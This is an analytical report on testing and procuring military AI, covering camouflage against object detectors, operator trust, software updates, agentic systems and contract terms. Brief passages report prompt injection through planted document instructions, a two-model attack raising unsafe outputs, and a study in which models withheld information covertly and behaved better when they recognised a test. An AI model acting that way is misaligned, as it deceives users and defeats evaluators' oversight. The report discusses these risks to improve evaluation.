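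Camouflage is a cheap countermeasure that can hurt image recognition. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those types, including the Leopard 2 tank and the PzH 2000 howitzer.

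The detector performed much worse, although most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible. It mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart once branches or nets covered the details it used. An opponent may therefore be able to make the software mislabel a vehicle without hiding it completely.

The developers could also respond with little effort. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the detector's score by 20.1 points on a 100-point scale for vehicles covered in foliage and by 14.4 points for those under nets. The gain was only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, which is rare in image generators' training data, and achieving it required further training of the generator on real examples.

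The researchers knew which kinds of camouflage they would face, and the camouflage stayed the same while they worked. The experiment therefore does not show how quickly an enemy could find the next weakness. It suggests that a supplier in a long war will have to keep retraining its model, just as drone makers in Ukraine keep changing their products. Each retrained model will differ from the one in the trial.

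An enemy can plant instructions in documents that a language model reads, and the model can mistake them for orders. Checking the format of incoming data does not solve this, because a malicious instruction can arrive in an ordinary file (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*). An exercise tests for such attacks only if the opposing force knows how to make them and has permission to try.

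### When the operator's habits change

Most military AI advises or assists a person, so the result also depends on when that person trusts it. Suppose targeting software makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. During a trial, an alert officer checks each one and catches eight of the errors, so two get through. Six months later, after a long run of good advice, the same officer catches only three, so seven get through even though the software is as accurate as before.

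An officer may also trust the software too little. If she rejects 30 of the 90 good recommendations, the unit misses targets that the software found. If she rechecks everything by hand, the unit may lose the speed that justified the purchase. Either habit can develop after a single memorable mistake.

Research on automation gives reasons to expect performance to change outside an exercise. Richard and colleagues summarise studies in which more automation improved routine work and often reduced operators' workload, but made them less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation failed. People who mostly watch a reliable system pay less attention to it. Showing them more of the system's reasoning helps in some tasks, but in others it makes them trust bad advice because it sounds plausible.

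A short exercise is a poor test of whether operators will trust an AI product too much or too little. The operators have only just met the product, they know they are being watched, and the supplier's engineers may be standing beside them. They also know that nobody will die if they approve the wrong target. An exercise may therefore understate over-reliance, or exaggerate distrust among soldiers who would have come to like the product.

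Officers may also have fewer decisions to review in an exercise than in combat. Software that proposes a new task for a unit every time something changes determines how many decisions an officer has to review, and it makes the most proposals when the fighting is heaviest. In studies of people who supervise remote or multiple vehicles, the time available to step in was one of the best predictors of whether they took over successfully. A trial in which an officer reviews 20 proposals an hour therefore shows little about how well that officer would review 200 an hour.

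A high approval rate may mean that the advice is good or that the officer has stopped reading it. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to measure how well people and systems worked together.

### A different version after the trial

The T-7A, a training jet Boeing is building for the US Air Force, is not an AI product, but it shows how a design change can affect test data. Boeing won the contract in 2018 with a design it expected to be close to the production aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Test T-7 Aircraft Could Help Air Force Make Up for Data*. The company planned to do much of the testing on its first two aircraft while it set up the factory.

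Those two aircraft had flown 548.5 hours by the end of fiscal year 2024. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* states that the office will exclude those flights' data from its final evaluation because the prototypes are "substantially different" from the aircraft under contract. DOT&E had reported a year earlier that Boeing had redesigned the wing and tail and changed the escape, oxygen and electrical systems and the flight control software. By the end of fiscal year 2024, the Air Force had flown only 46.9 hours in the newer aircraft.

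The early flights helped Boeing find and fix problems, but they could not show how well the final aircraft would work. In January 2025 the Air Force announced that it would buy four more test aircraft to help it collect data faster, and that it would delay the first production order by a year. In its next annual report, DOT&E still excluded the prototype data and said that developmental testing would end by the last quarter of 2027, more than a year later than it had forecast.

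A supplier can replace the AI model inside a drone or a planning tool without changing anything on the outside, and the product may keep its name, so a buyer could miss the change more easily than a new wing. Models may also change much more often than hardware, given the US order to make commercial models available to the forces within 30 days of their release.

An update can make the software worse, as happened at Project Maven in 2019 or 2020. According to the National Academies, all earlier updates to one of its image recognition models had improved every measure, but the next one scored lower than the version in use. Users needed the update urgently, and the team considered whether its tests might be at fault. It repeated them with more data, got the same result and held the update back.

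The supplier had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had not tested the new version enough. The team found the fault because it had its own test pictures, which the supplier had never seen. If the team had relied on the earlier trial, or on the steady improvement since then, it would have sent out a new version that was worse than the previous one.

### Systems that change without an update

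Agentic AI can change after testing even if nobody installs anything. In June 2026 the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues asked whether existing test methods can support such promises.

The researchers extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and found eight common ones.

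| What testers assume | How an agentic system can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort the system's behaviour into groups and test a sample from each | Two actions of the same type can have very different consequences |
| They know what information the system will receive | The system chooses which sources to search |
| The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | Tools and other agents can join after the test |
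| Repeated runs are independent and come from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour under the same version number |
| The goal stays fixed | The system reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that work separately will work predictably together | One agent's output becomes another's input, and errors can spread |
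| A person can supervise and intervene | The operator has less time and a poorer understanding of what the system is doing |

The review illustrates the first row with an invented example. A system proposes moving a maintenance unit between bases and also moving a unit that is protecting the main attack, which is due to start in an hour. A tester who treats both as "unit reassignments" and checks only the first would miss the dangerous move.

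The fourth row matters because longer tasks give a tool more chances to make an error. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and the steps are independent, the tool will complete a 20-step task without error 67 per cent of the time and a 50-step task 36 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, so the true figures could be higher or lower. But a tool that did well on short tasks in an exercise might still do badly on longer ones in a campaign.

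Language models can also give different advice in the same situation. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes an experiment in which five models advised on a simulated crisis, with randomness at the default setting. Every model gave recommendations that differed in substance as well as wording. The most inconsistent set of recommendations scored 0.73 on the study's scale, where a higher number means less agreement. The models were more consistent when responding to a specific incident than when advising on the crisis in general.

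A staff exercise that uses an AI planning tool once shows observers only one of the many plans the tool might have produced. Even if that plan is excellent, a commander at the front may get a different one. The different plan may also be good, and newer models may be more consistent, but a single run can't establish either.

Models can also behave unexpectedly when combined. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 per cent of the time by using either model alone. The setting was not military, but the experiment shows that testing each part of a system separately does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

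### Good data and a broken argument

The review's main point is about the assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The claim might be that a tool keeps an accurate picture of the ships in an area, and the evidence might be 200 test runs with few errors. The case also needs reasons to believe that those runs predict what the tool will do on a real ship, and agentic AI mainly weakens those reasons.

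Suppose testers started each of the 200 runs with an empty memory and a fixed list of sensors, and recorded everything correctly. On the ship, the tool runs for weeks, and its picture of the situation carries over from one watch to the next. It stores its own guesses beside the actual sightings, and the officer taking over cannot tell them apart. Later guesses may build on earlier ones. Because the software version is the same, the usual rules don't require a new test.

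The 200 results are still true, but they describe the tool with an empty memory. Clearing the memory at every watch would bring the tool closer to the tested version but remove the continuity the navy wanted. More runs with an empty memory would narrow the confidence interval for a version that nobody uses.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as claims about one task under stated conditions, if some immature methods improve. They acknowledge that they inferred the weaknesses from how the tests and the systems work, without running an agentic system to see whether the tests failed. They also acknowledge that they saw only public documents, so secret programmes or the informal practice of experienced testers may already deal with some of the problems. The review is best read as a list of questions for a supplier, since a particular product may avoid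 several of these weaknesses. A tool with no lasting memory and a fixed set of sources, for example, is much easier to test.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they detect signs that someone is testing them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI measured this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They counted covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, across 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated settings. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

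However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

The researchers designed these settings to provoke misconduct, so the rates do not predict how often a military planning tool would mislead its users. But an exercise contains many clues that it is not real, such as invented countries and messages marked "exercise". If a tool behaves better when it detects these clues, its good conduct in the exercise is weaker evidence of good conduct in war. This problem applies to language models and similar systems, but not to a drone's terminal guidance, which has no comparable way to detect that the tank in front of it is a test dummy.

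### Conventional weapons vary too

Testers of ordinary weapons could argue that they have always faced these problems. The Predator could not take off in rain, and the Sergeant York could not reach helicopters that stayed far enough away. Enemies have for decades adapted to radars and missiles, crews misuse equipment, and manufacturers change designs after a trial. The National Academies agree that testing AI has much in common with testing aircraft and weapons, and that the same basic engineering principles apply.

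Many of the differences between AI and other military equipment are differences of degree. AI software can change much more often than an airframe, and it can be more sensitive to details that people hardly notice. Gunners have tables that show how wind and air temperature affect a shell, because engineers know which factors matter and how, but no one has such a table for a neural network. Testers might carefully vary the range, light and weather without thinking to vary the patch of ground each vehicle stands on.

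Traditional test methods still work fairly well for a drone that uses fixed software to steer towards a target chosen by its pilot. Testers can keep the software version the same, vary the conditions and count hits, and the results will usually apply to similar conditions. Unlike a shell or a missile, an agentic planning tool can choose its own information, carry memories from one task to the next and behave differently when it detects a test, so its exercise results may be less likely to hold elsewhere.

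An AI system resembles a staff officer, who also learns, varies from day to day and may work harder during an inspection. Armies manage this by giving officers limited authority, supervising them and reassessing them throughout their careers. But systems built on one underlying model can all fail for the same reason, as Richard and colleagues warn, whereas officers have different backgrounds and seldom all make the same mistake. If every division uses the same planning model, an enemy who finds a way to mislead it in one headquarters may be able to mislead it in all of them.

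## Test designs and contract terms that strengthen the evidence

Buyers get the most from decisions they make before a trial, because the results can't show how a drone would have performed under jamming if nobody jammed it.

To see how the remedies work, suppose an army wants a small drone whose software finds armoured vehicles in its video and marks them for the operator. One supplier's drone found 46 of 50 vehicles in a brigade exercise, and the brigade commander wants 3,000 of the drones. But most of the vehicles stood uncovered in farmland, and the exercise staff rarely jammed the radios.

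### State the claim and plan the conditions

The supplier claims that the drone "finds tanks reliably", which is too vague to test. The army's testers rewrite the claim to say that the drone, running software version 3.1 and operated by an ordinary soldier with two days' training, finds at least 70 per cent of the armoured vehicles within 500 metres of its flight path. It must do this by day, in farmland and woodland, with or without camouflage nets and with or without jamming. These conditions are the operational envelope.

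Writing such a claim takes almost no effort, but it forces the army to decide what it needs. This doesn't work if a supplier persuades the army to accept a range of operating conditions so narrow that any drone would pass.

The testers then vary terrain, nets and jamming according to a plan. Each has two settings, which makes eight combinations. Twenty soldiers each fly once in every combination, in random order, with one vehicle to find per flight. Without the random order, all the jammed flights might take place on a windy afternoon, and the testers might blame jamming for the effect of the wind.

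| Terrain and camouflage | Found without jamming | Found with jamming | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, no nets | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 92.5 per cent |
| Farmland, nets | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 77.5 per cent |
| Woodland, no nets | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 82.5 per cent |
| Woodland, nets | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 47.5 per cent |
| **All flights** | 62 of 80 | 58 of 80 | **75 per cent** |

The average is above 70 per cent, but the drone found fewer than half the vehicles under nets in woodland. The 95 per cent interval for that combination is 33 to 63 per cent, entirely below the requirement.

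Changing one condition at a time would have hidden this. Nets alone lowered the result by 15 points and woodland alone by ten, so a tester who never combined them would have expected about 67.5 per cent with both. The plan also uses flights efficiently, because all 160 contribute to every comparison, with 80 jammed flights against 80 clear ones, for example. If the testers had flown a baseline and then changed each condition separately, the same 160 flights would have compared only 40 against 40 each time.

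The main drawback is that each extra condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions would make 1,024. Planners usually fly a balanced selection instead, such as eight of the 16 combinations for four conditions. They can still estimate the effect of each condition but can no longer separate some joint effects, such as that of nets in woodland.

Simulation can cover some of the conditions that live trials miss. The US Army Test and Evaluation Command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges. Its officials told GAO that they can run far more repetitions on these models than on the ground, including in weather the range does not have that day. A simulation includes only the effects its designers put in, so testers need live runs to check it.

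A test plan also fails if the testers vary the wrong things. If every vehicle stays on the same patch of ground, software that has learned to recognize the background instead of the vehicles will keep scoring well, so the testers should move the vehicles between flights.

### Keep some scenarios from the suppliers

The army could drop netted vehicles in woodland from the envelope. In the remaining conditions, the drone found 101 of 120 vehicles, or 84 per cent. But that figure would overstate the drone's performance, because the army would have excluded the worst conditions after seeing the results. The army would need new flights to test the narrower claim.

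The testers have held back a second site, where the supplier has never seen the ground or the vehicle positions. The drone finds 48 of the 60 vehicles there, or 80 per cent, with an interval of 68 to 88 per cent. The small drop could be due to chance. The low end of the interval is just under the requirement, so the evidence that the drone meets it is good but not conclusive.

Withheld scenarios have worked in practice. Project Maven's team caught a bad software update because it had test pictures the supplier had never seen. Companies in the second Gauntlet did not get the full scenarios in advance.

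Hidden scenarios are expensive because testers must find another site and keep it secret. Each scenario also loses its value once the supplier's engineers have watched it or used recordings of it to train the system, so testers need a steady supply of new ones. The hidden scenarios should stay within the stated operating conditions, because a supplier who promised daylight performance can fairly object to an unannounced night flight.

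### Bring in testers early

Testers who join before the army signs a contract can notice that nobody has booked a jammer, or that the draft gives the army no right to the flight recordings. GAO found gaps in American policy on involving testers this early. The Defense Department's developmental testing policy gives testers a part in the acquisition strategy on the software pathway and in the middle tier, but not in major programmes. Its operational testing policy gives them a part in all three. Neither policy guarantees testers access to the supplier's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the product that they could test cheaply under many conditions.

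Officials have drafted a revision that would give the test team a part in writing the requirements and the contract as well.

Early involvement takes up testers' time, some of it spent on products that the army never buys. It can also weaken their independence, since people who helped to shape a programme may be slow to criticise it. The army can reduce that risk by giving the final evaluation to different staff.

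Early testing helps only if testers share the results quickly. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had traditionally waited to share their findings until someone signed the final report, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs.

### Record every flight and freeze the software

The army should collect its own data during the event. In the example, testers put satellite trackers on the target vehicles and keep their own copy of the drone's video, so they can check each marked vehicle against its true position. At Fort Bliss in 1984, the contractor processed the Sergeant York's test data, which left the Army dependent on a company with production at stake.

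The testers log every launch, including failed take-offs and abandoned flights. They decide beforehand what justifies excluding a flight, such as a target vehicle breaking down. Without such a rule, people will be tempted to find reasons to discard the bad flights.

The log should also separate what the software did from what the operator corrected. Suppose the software marks 80 of 100 objects correctly and an alert operator fixes 12 of its 20 mistakes. Together they get 92 right. If a tired operator fixes only four, they get 84 right, even though the software performed the same. Testers can measure alertness by planting a few wrong markings and counting how many the operator catches, but they must do this only with unarmed drones.

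To keep a record of the exact version they tested, testers calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. They store it with the model weights and settings. For an agentic tool, they also need a copy of its memory and a list of its connected sources.

A freeze prevents the supplier from repairing a fault that appears on the first morning. To allow for repairs, the army can hold frozen flights first and a repair period afterwards, and count the flights in each period separately. Freezing is harder when the model runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can change it without touching the drone. The buyer then needs a local copy or a contractual promise to keep the frozen version available.

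The opposing force should get a sample drone some weeks before the trial, along with a small budget and permission to try any attack that is safe. Its attacks should come in a separate block after the planned flights, so that the planned flights still allow a fair comparison between suppliers. The separate block gives an idea of how quickly an enemy could degrade the product. Even a good opposing force has only weeks, while an enemy has the whole war, so the degradation seen in the trial is closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

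### From the result to a limited order

The army can now write an assurance case that a sceptical officer could check line by line:

- **Claim:** version 3.1 finds at least 70 per cent of armoured vehicles in the stated conditions, excluding vehicles under nets in woodland.
- **Evidence:** 101 of 120 planned flights and 48 of 60 flights on withheld ground.
- **Why the evidence should apply:** ordinary soldiers flew the drone, the delivered software has the same fingerprint, and the brigade will operate in similar country in summer.
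- **Gaps:** night, snow, stronger jammers, and vehicle types that were not on the range.
- **Expiry:** after six months, or as soon as the software, the camera or the region changes.

The third line needs the most scrutiny, because the review of 240 test practices found that agentic AI mainly weakens the link between sound data and the claim they are meant to support. Setting the expiry date requires judging how fast the enemy and the product will change. Three months might suit a cheap attack drone, while two years could be reasonable for software that plans fuel deliveries.

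An assurance case takes skilled people weeks to write and has to be kept up to date. It fails when its writers collect only supporting evidence. One remedy is to pay a second team to look for the weakest assumption.

On this evidence, the army orders 300 drones instead of 3,000. At $5,000 per drone, it commits $1.5 million of a possible $15 million. It also tells the brigade not to rely on the software against vehicles under nets in woods. The contract includes options on the other 2,700 drones that depend on further results, rather than on calendar dates as the Sergeant York's did.

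Small orders raise the price of each drone and make it harder for a supplier to finance a factory. The army can reduce these problems by announcing the full quantity and the conditions for each batch. A staged order protects the army less once its units depend on the product, because officials will then be tempted to waive the next condition.

### Monitoring and a retest

GAO warned in 2022 that AI in service "needs to be continuously monitored" in case new data make it worse, as quoted in HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. GAO later asked officials on ten Department of Defense AI projects about their plans, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their product after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects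 were at an early stage, which may partly excuse this, but a buyer who signs a contract before anyone has planned the monitoring may not get the data needed for it.

In the example, two soldiers watch a random sample of recordings each month and note whether the software found each of 50 vehicles. The software would miss about ten if it performed as it did on the withheld ground. The army orders a retest if it misses 17 or more.

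| True share found | Chance of triggering a retest in a given month |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent (no change) | 1.4 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 84 per cent |

False alarms would occur about once every six years. A collapse in performance would probably show within a month, but a slow decline might take several. A lower threshold would catch a slow decline sooner but cause more needless retests. Drones that jammers bring down may send back no video, so the sample could also miss the flights the army most wants to see.

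Other events should lead to a retest without waiting for the numbers.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, software or settings | Old and new versions on the same withheld recordings, then a few live flights |
| New camera, radio or airframe | Live flights in the conditions that the part affects |
| New region, season or enemy vehicle | Flights or pictures from the new conditions |
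| Too many misses in the monthly sample | The conditions in which the misses occurred |
| A dangerous mistake, such as marking a friendly vehicle as hostile | Suspend the function, find the cause, then test the repair |
| Expiry of the assurance case | A sample of the original flights |

Four months after delivery, the supplier offers version 3.2, which it has trained on more pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The testers run both versions on 600 recorded passes over vehicles, each from a different flight and none known to the supplier.

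| | Version 3.1 found | Version 3.2 found | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets in woodland (200 passes) | 95 | 123 | 34 | 6 |
| All other conditions (400 passes) | 336 | 320 | 8 | 24 |
| **Total (600 passes)** | 431 | **443** | 42 | 30 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement from 72 to 74 per cent, even though the share fell from 84 to 80 per cent in the conditions for which the army bought the drone. Running both versions on the same recordings makes such a fall easier to detect, because the testers need to look only at the passes where the versions disagree. Outside netted woodland, the versions disagreed on 32 passes, and the old version was right on 24 of them. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about once in 140 comparisons.

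The brigade therefore keeps version 3.1 while the supplier works on the loss. A brigade that faced mostly camouflaged armour in forests could reasonably choose the new version. Comparing versions on recordings takes hours instead of weeks, but it cannot show how the update affects the operator or the drone's steering, so every version still needs live flights before it goes into service.

### Terms to settle before choosing a winner

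These measures work only if the contract gives the army the data and the right to refuse an update. The army should ask for both while several suppliers are still competing for the order, because the winner has less reason to agree.

A data clause gives the army the raw recordings, the logs and a record of which model went into each release, and lets independent testers use them. Suppliers will resist handing over training data or model weights, which may be their most valuable property. A buyer can often manage without them if it has the right to run the delivered model on its own test recordings and keep the results.

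An update clause should require the vendor to give notice, list the changes and allow time for a retest, and it should forbid automatic installation. The old version has to remain available in case the new one fails. Such a clause can conflict with Hegseth's order to make new commercial models available within 30 days. Keeping a set of withheld recordings ready for testing makes it easier to meet that deadline without skipping the retest. Urgent security repairs need a faster process that allows installation before the retest.

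A withdrawal clause lets the army switch off one function, such as automatic marking, and keep flying the drone by hand. It can also require the supplier to repair the fault at its own expense. The performance measure in the clause should be close to the mission, which the Sergeant York's warranty did not cover. The clause is weakest when the army has no replacement, which is another reason to keep a second supplier.

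GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) advises federal agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Sharing examples of clauses that worked would save each programme office from negotiating these terms from scratch.

### What officials have agreed to do

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on American test policy. They would require testers to help shape acquisition strategies, to test in repeated cycles with digital twins, and to arrange regular feedback from users. The Department of Defense and the services accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026.

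| Who must act | Reply | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, test and engineering policy (3) | Accepted | End of 2026 |
| Department of Defense, acquisition policy (1) | Accepted | January 2028 |
| Army (3) | Accepted | End of 2027 |
| Air Force (3) | Partly accepted | End of 2026 |
| Navy (3) | Two partly accepted, one rejected | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |

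The Navy rejected a requirement for formal agreements on user feedback. It plans only to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning groups. That may be enough where managers want the advice, but managers who don't want it can ignore the recommendation.

Practice lags behind policy. GAO looked at eight weapon programmes and found no evidence that any had used these methods. It did not judge whether Hegseth's reforms of November 2025 would help, because it had finished its draft before then. Those reforms order better test infrastructure but also less test oversight.

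In 2023 GAO found that the US Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. CDAO has since published detailed advice on testing it. But GAO notes that testing guidance, unlike binding policy, is generally optional, so a programme office short of time can usually skip it.

CDAO also has few people to promote it. Its Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress. GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while CDAO was reorganising. At the time the department counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person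 in the division.

That ratio overstates the problem somewhat, because the services and agencies are supposed to carry out most of the work. But they have struggled too. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The council where offices share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four offices told GAO they had difficulties during that period that closer cooperation might have eased.

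In GAO's survey of the ten projects, most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the department's principles, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match those principles. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since a team that has looked for risks is better placed than one that has not. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378. The department agreed to address the staffing and define the council's duties, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reported.

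JSP 936 is a directive that sets Britain's rules on dependable AI in defence. The UK government's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) refers to it in describing how the Ministry of Defence governs AI. A directive is harder to ignore than optional guidance, but officials still have to turn it into test conditions and contract terms for each product.

### Scarce ranges, fast enemies and the cost of delay

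Supporters of faster buying can object that armies lack the ranges and testers for this much testing. The 220 flights in the example would take about five days at 20 minutes each, with two lanes open eight hours a day, which is reasonable for an order of 3,000 drones. Skilled people are harder to find. Officials in several services told GAO that they cannot match private salaries. Air Force and Navy officials added that testers depend on each programme for money, so a small programme may be unable to pay for digital tools. Defense News reports that DOT&E also has far fewer staff than before the 2025 cuts. The services could save effort by sharing test recordings and testing several suppliers at once.

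A second objection is that the enemy changes faster than a test plan, which is true of any plan that takes a year to approve. The army can use expiry dates, monthly samples and quick comparisons of software versions to tell when results are out of date, but not to predict the next countermeasure.

The most serious objection to testing is that soldiers die while an army tests. Suppose a working product would save five lives a month, while a hidden fault would lead to 20 deaths before anyone found it. A month-long test that was sure to reveal the fault would be justified only if the chance of such a fault was above 20 per cent. If the test took a week, the threshold would be about 6 per cent. Real tests miss some faults, which raises both thresholds. Short tests are therefore easier to justify than long ones, and an army may be right not to delay at all when the product is simple and the need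 desperate. Even then, it can give the first small batch to the units that need it most and collect data from them.

Repeated short competitions that get harder each round, like the Gauntlets, address these objections fairly well for cheap drones. Many suppliers share one range, the organisers can add the enemy's latest methods to each round, and troops receive drones between rounds. Six months between rounds is still a long gap, so the buyer needs monitoring and retests in between.

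Rising difficulty also makes progress hard to measure, since a drone may score lower in a later round only because the tasks were harder. Organisers can fly an unchanged drone from the previous round as a reference. If it hit on 85 per cent of flights last time and manages 60 per cent under new jamming, a newcomer that hits on 70 per cent under the same jamming is an improvement. Organisers should also set a minimum hit rate before the event, so that the best of a weak field does not automatically win a large order.

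Competitions are much less useful for finding rare and dangerous faults, so fuzes and safety systems need separate bench and range tests. Competitions also suit command software poorly, because an agentic tool may go wrong only after weeks of use. A buyer would do better to run such a tool beside the existing staff for a month, compare its recommendations with theirs, and let it act only on the tasks where its record is good.
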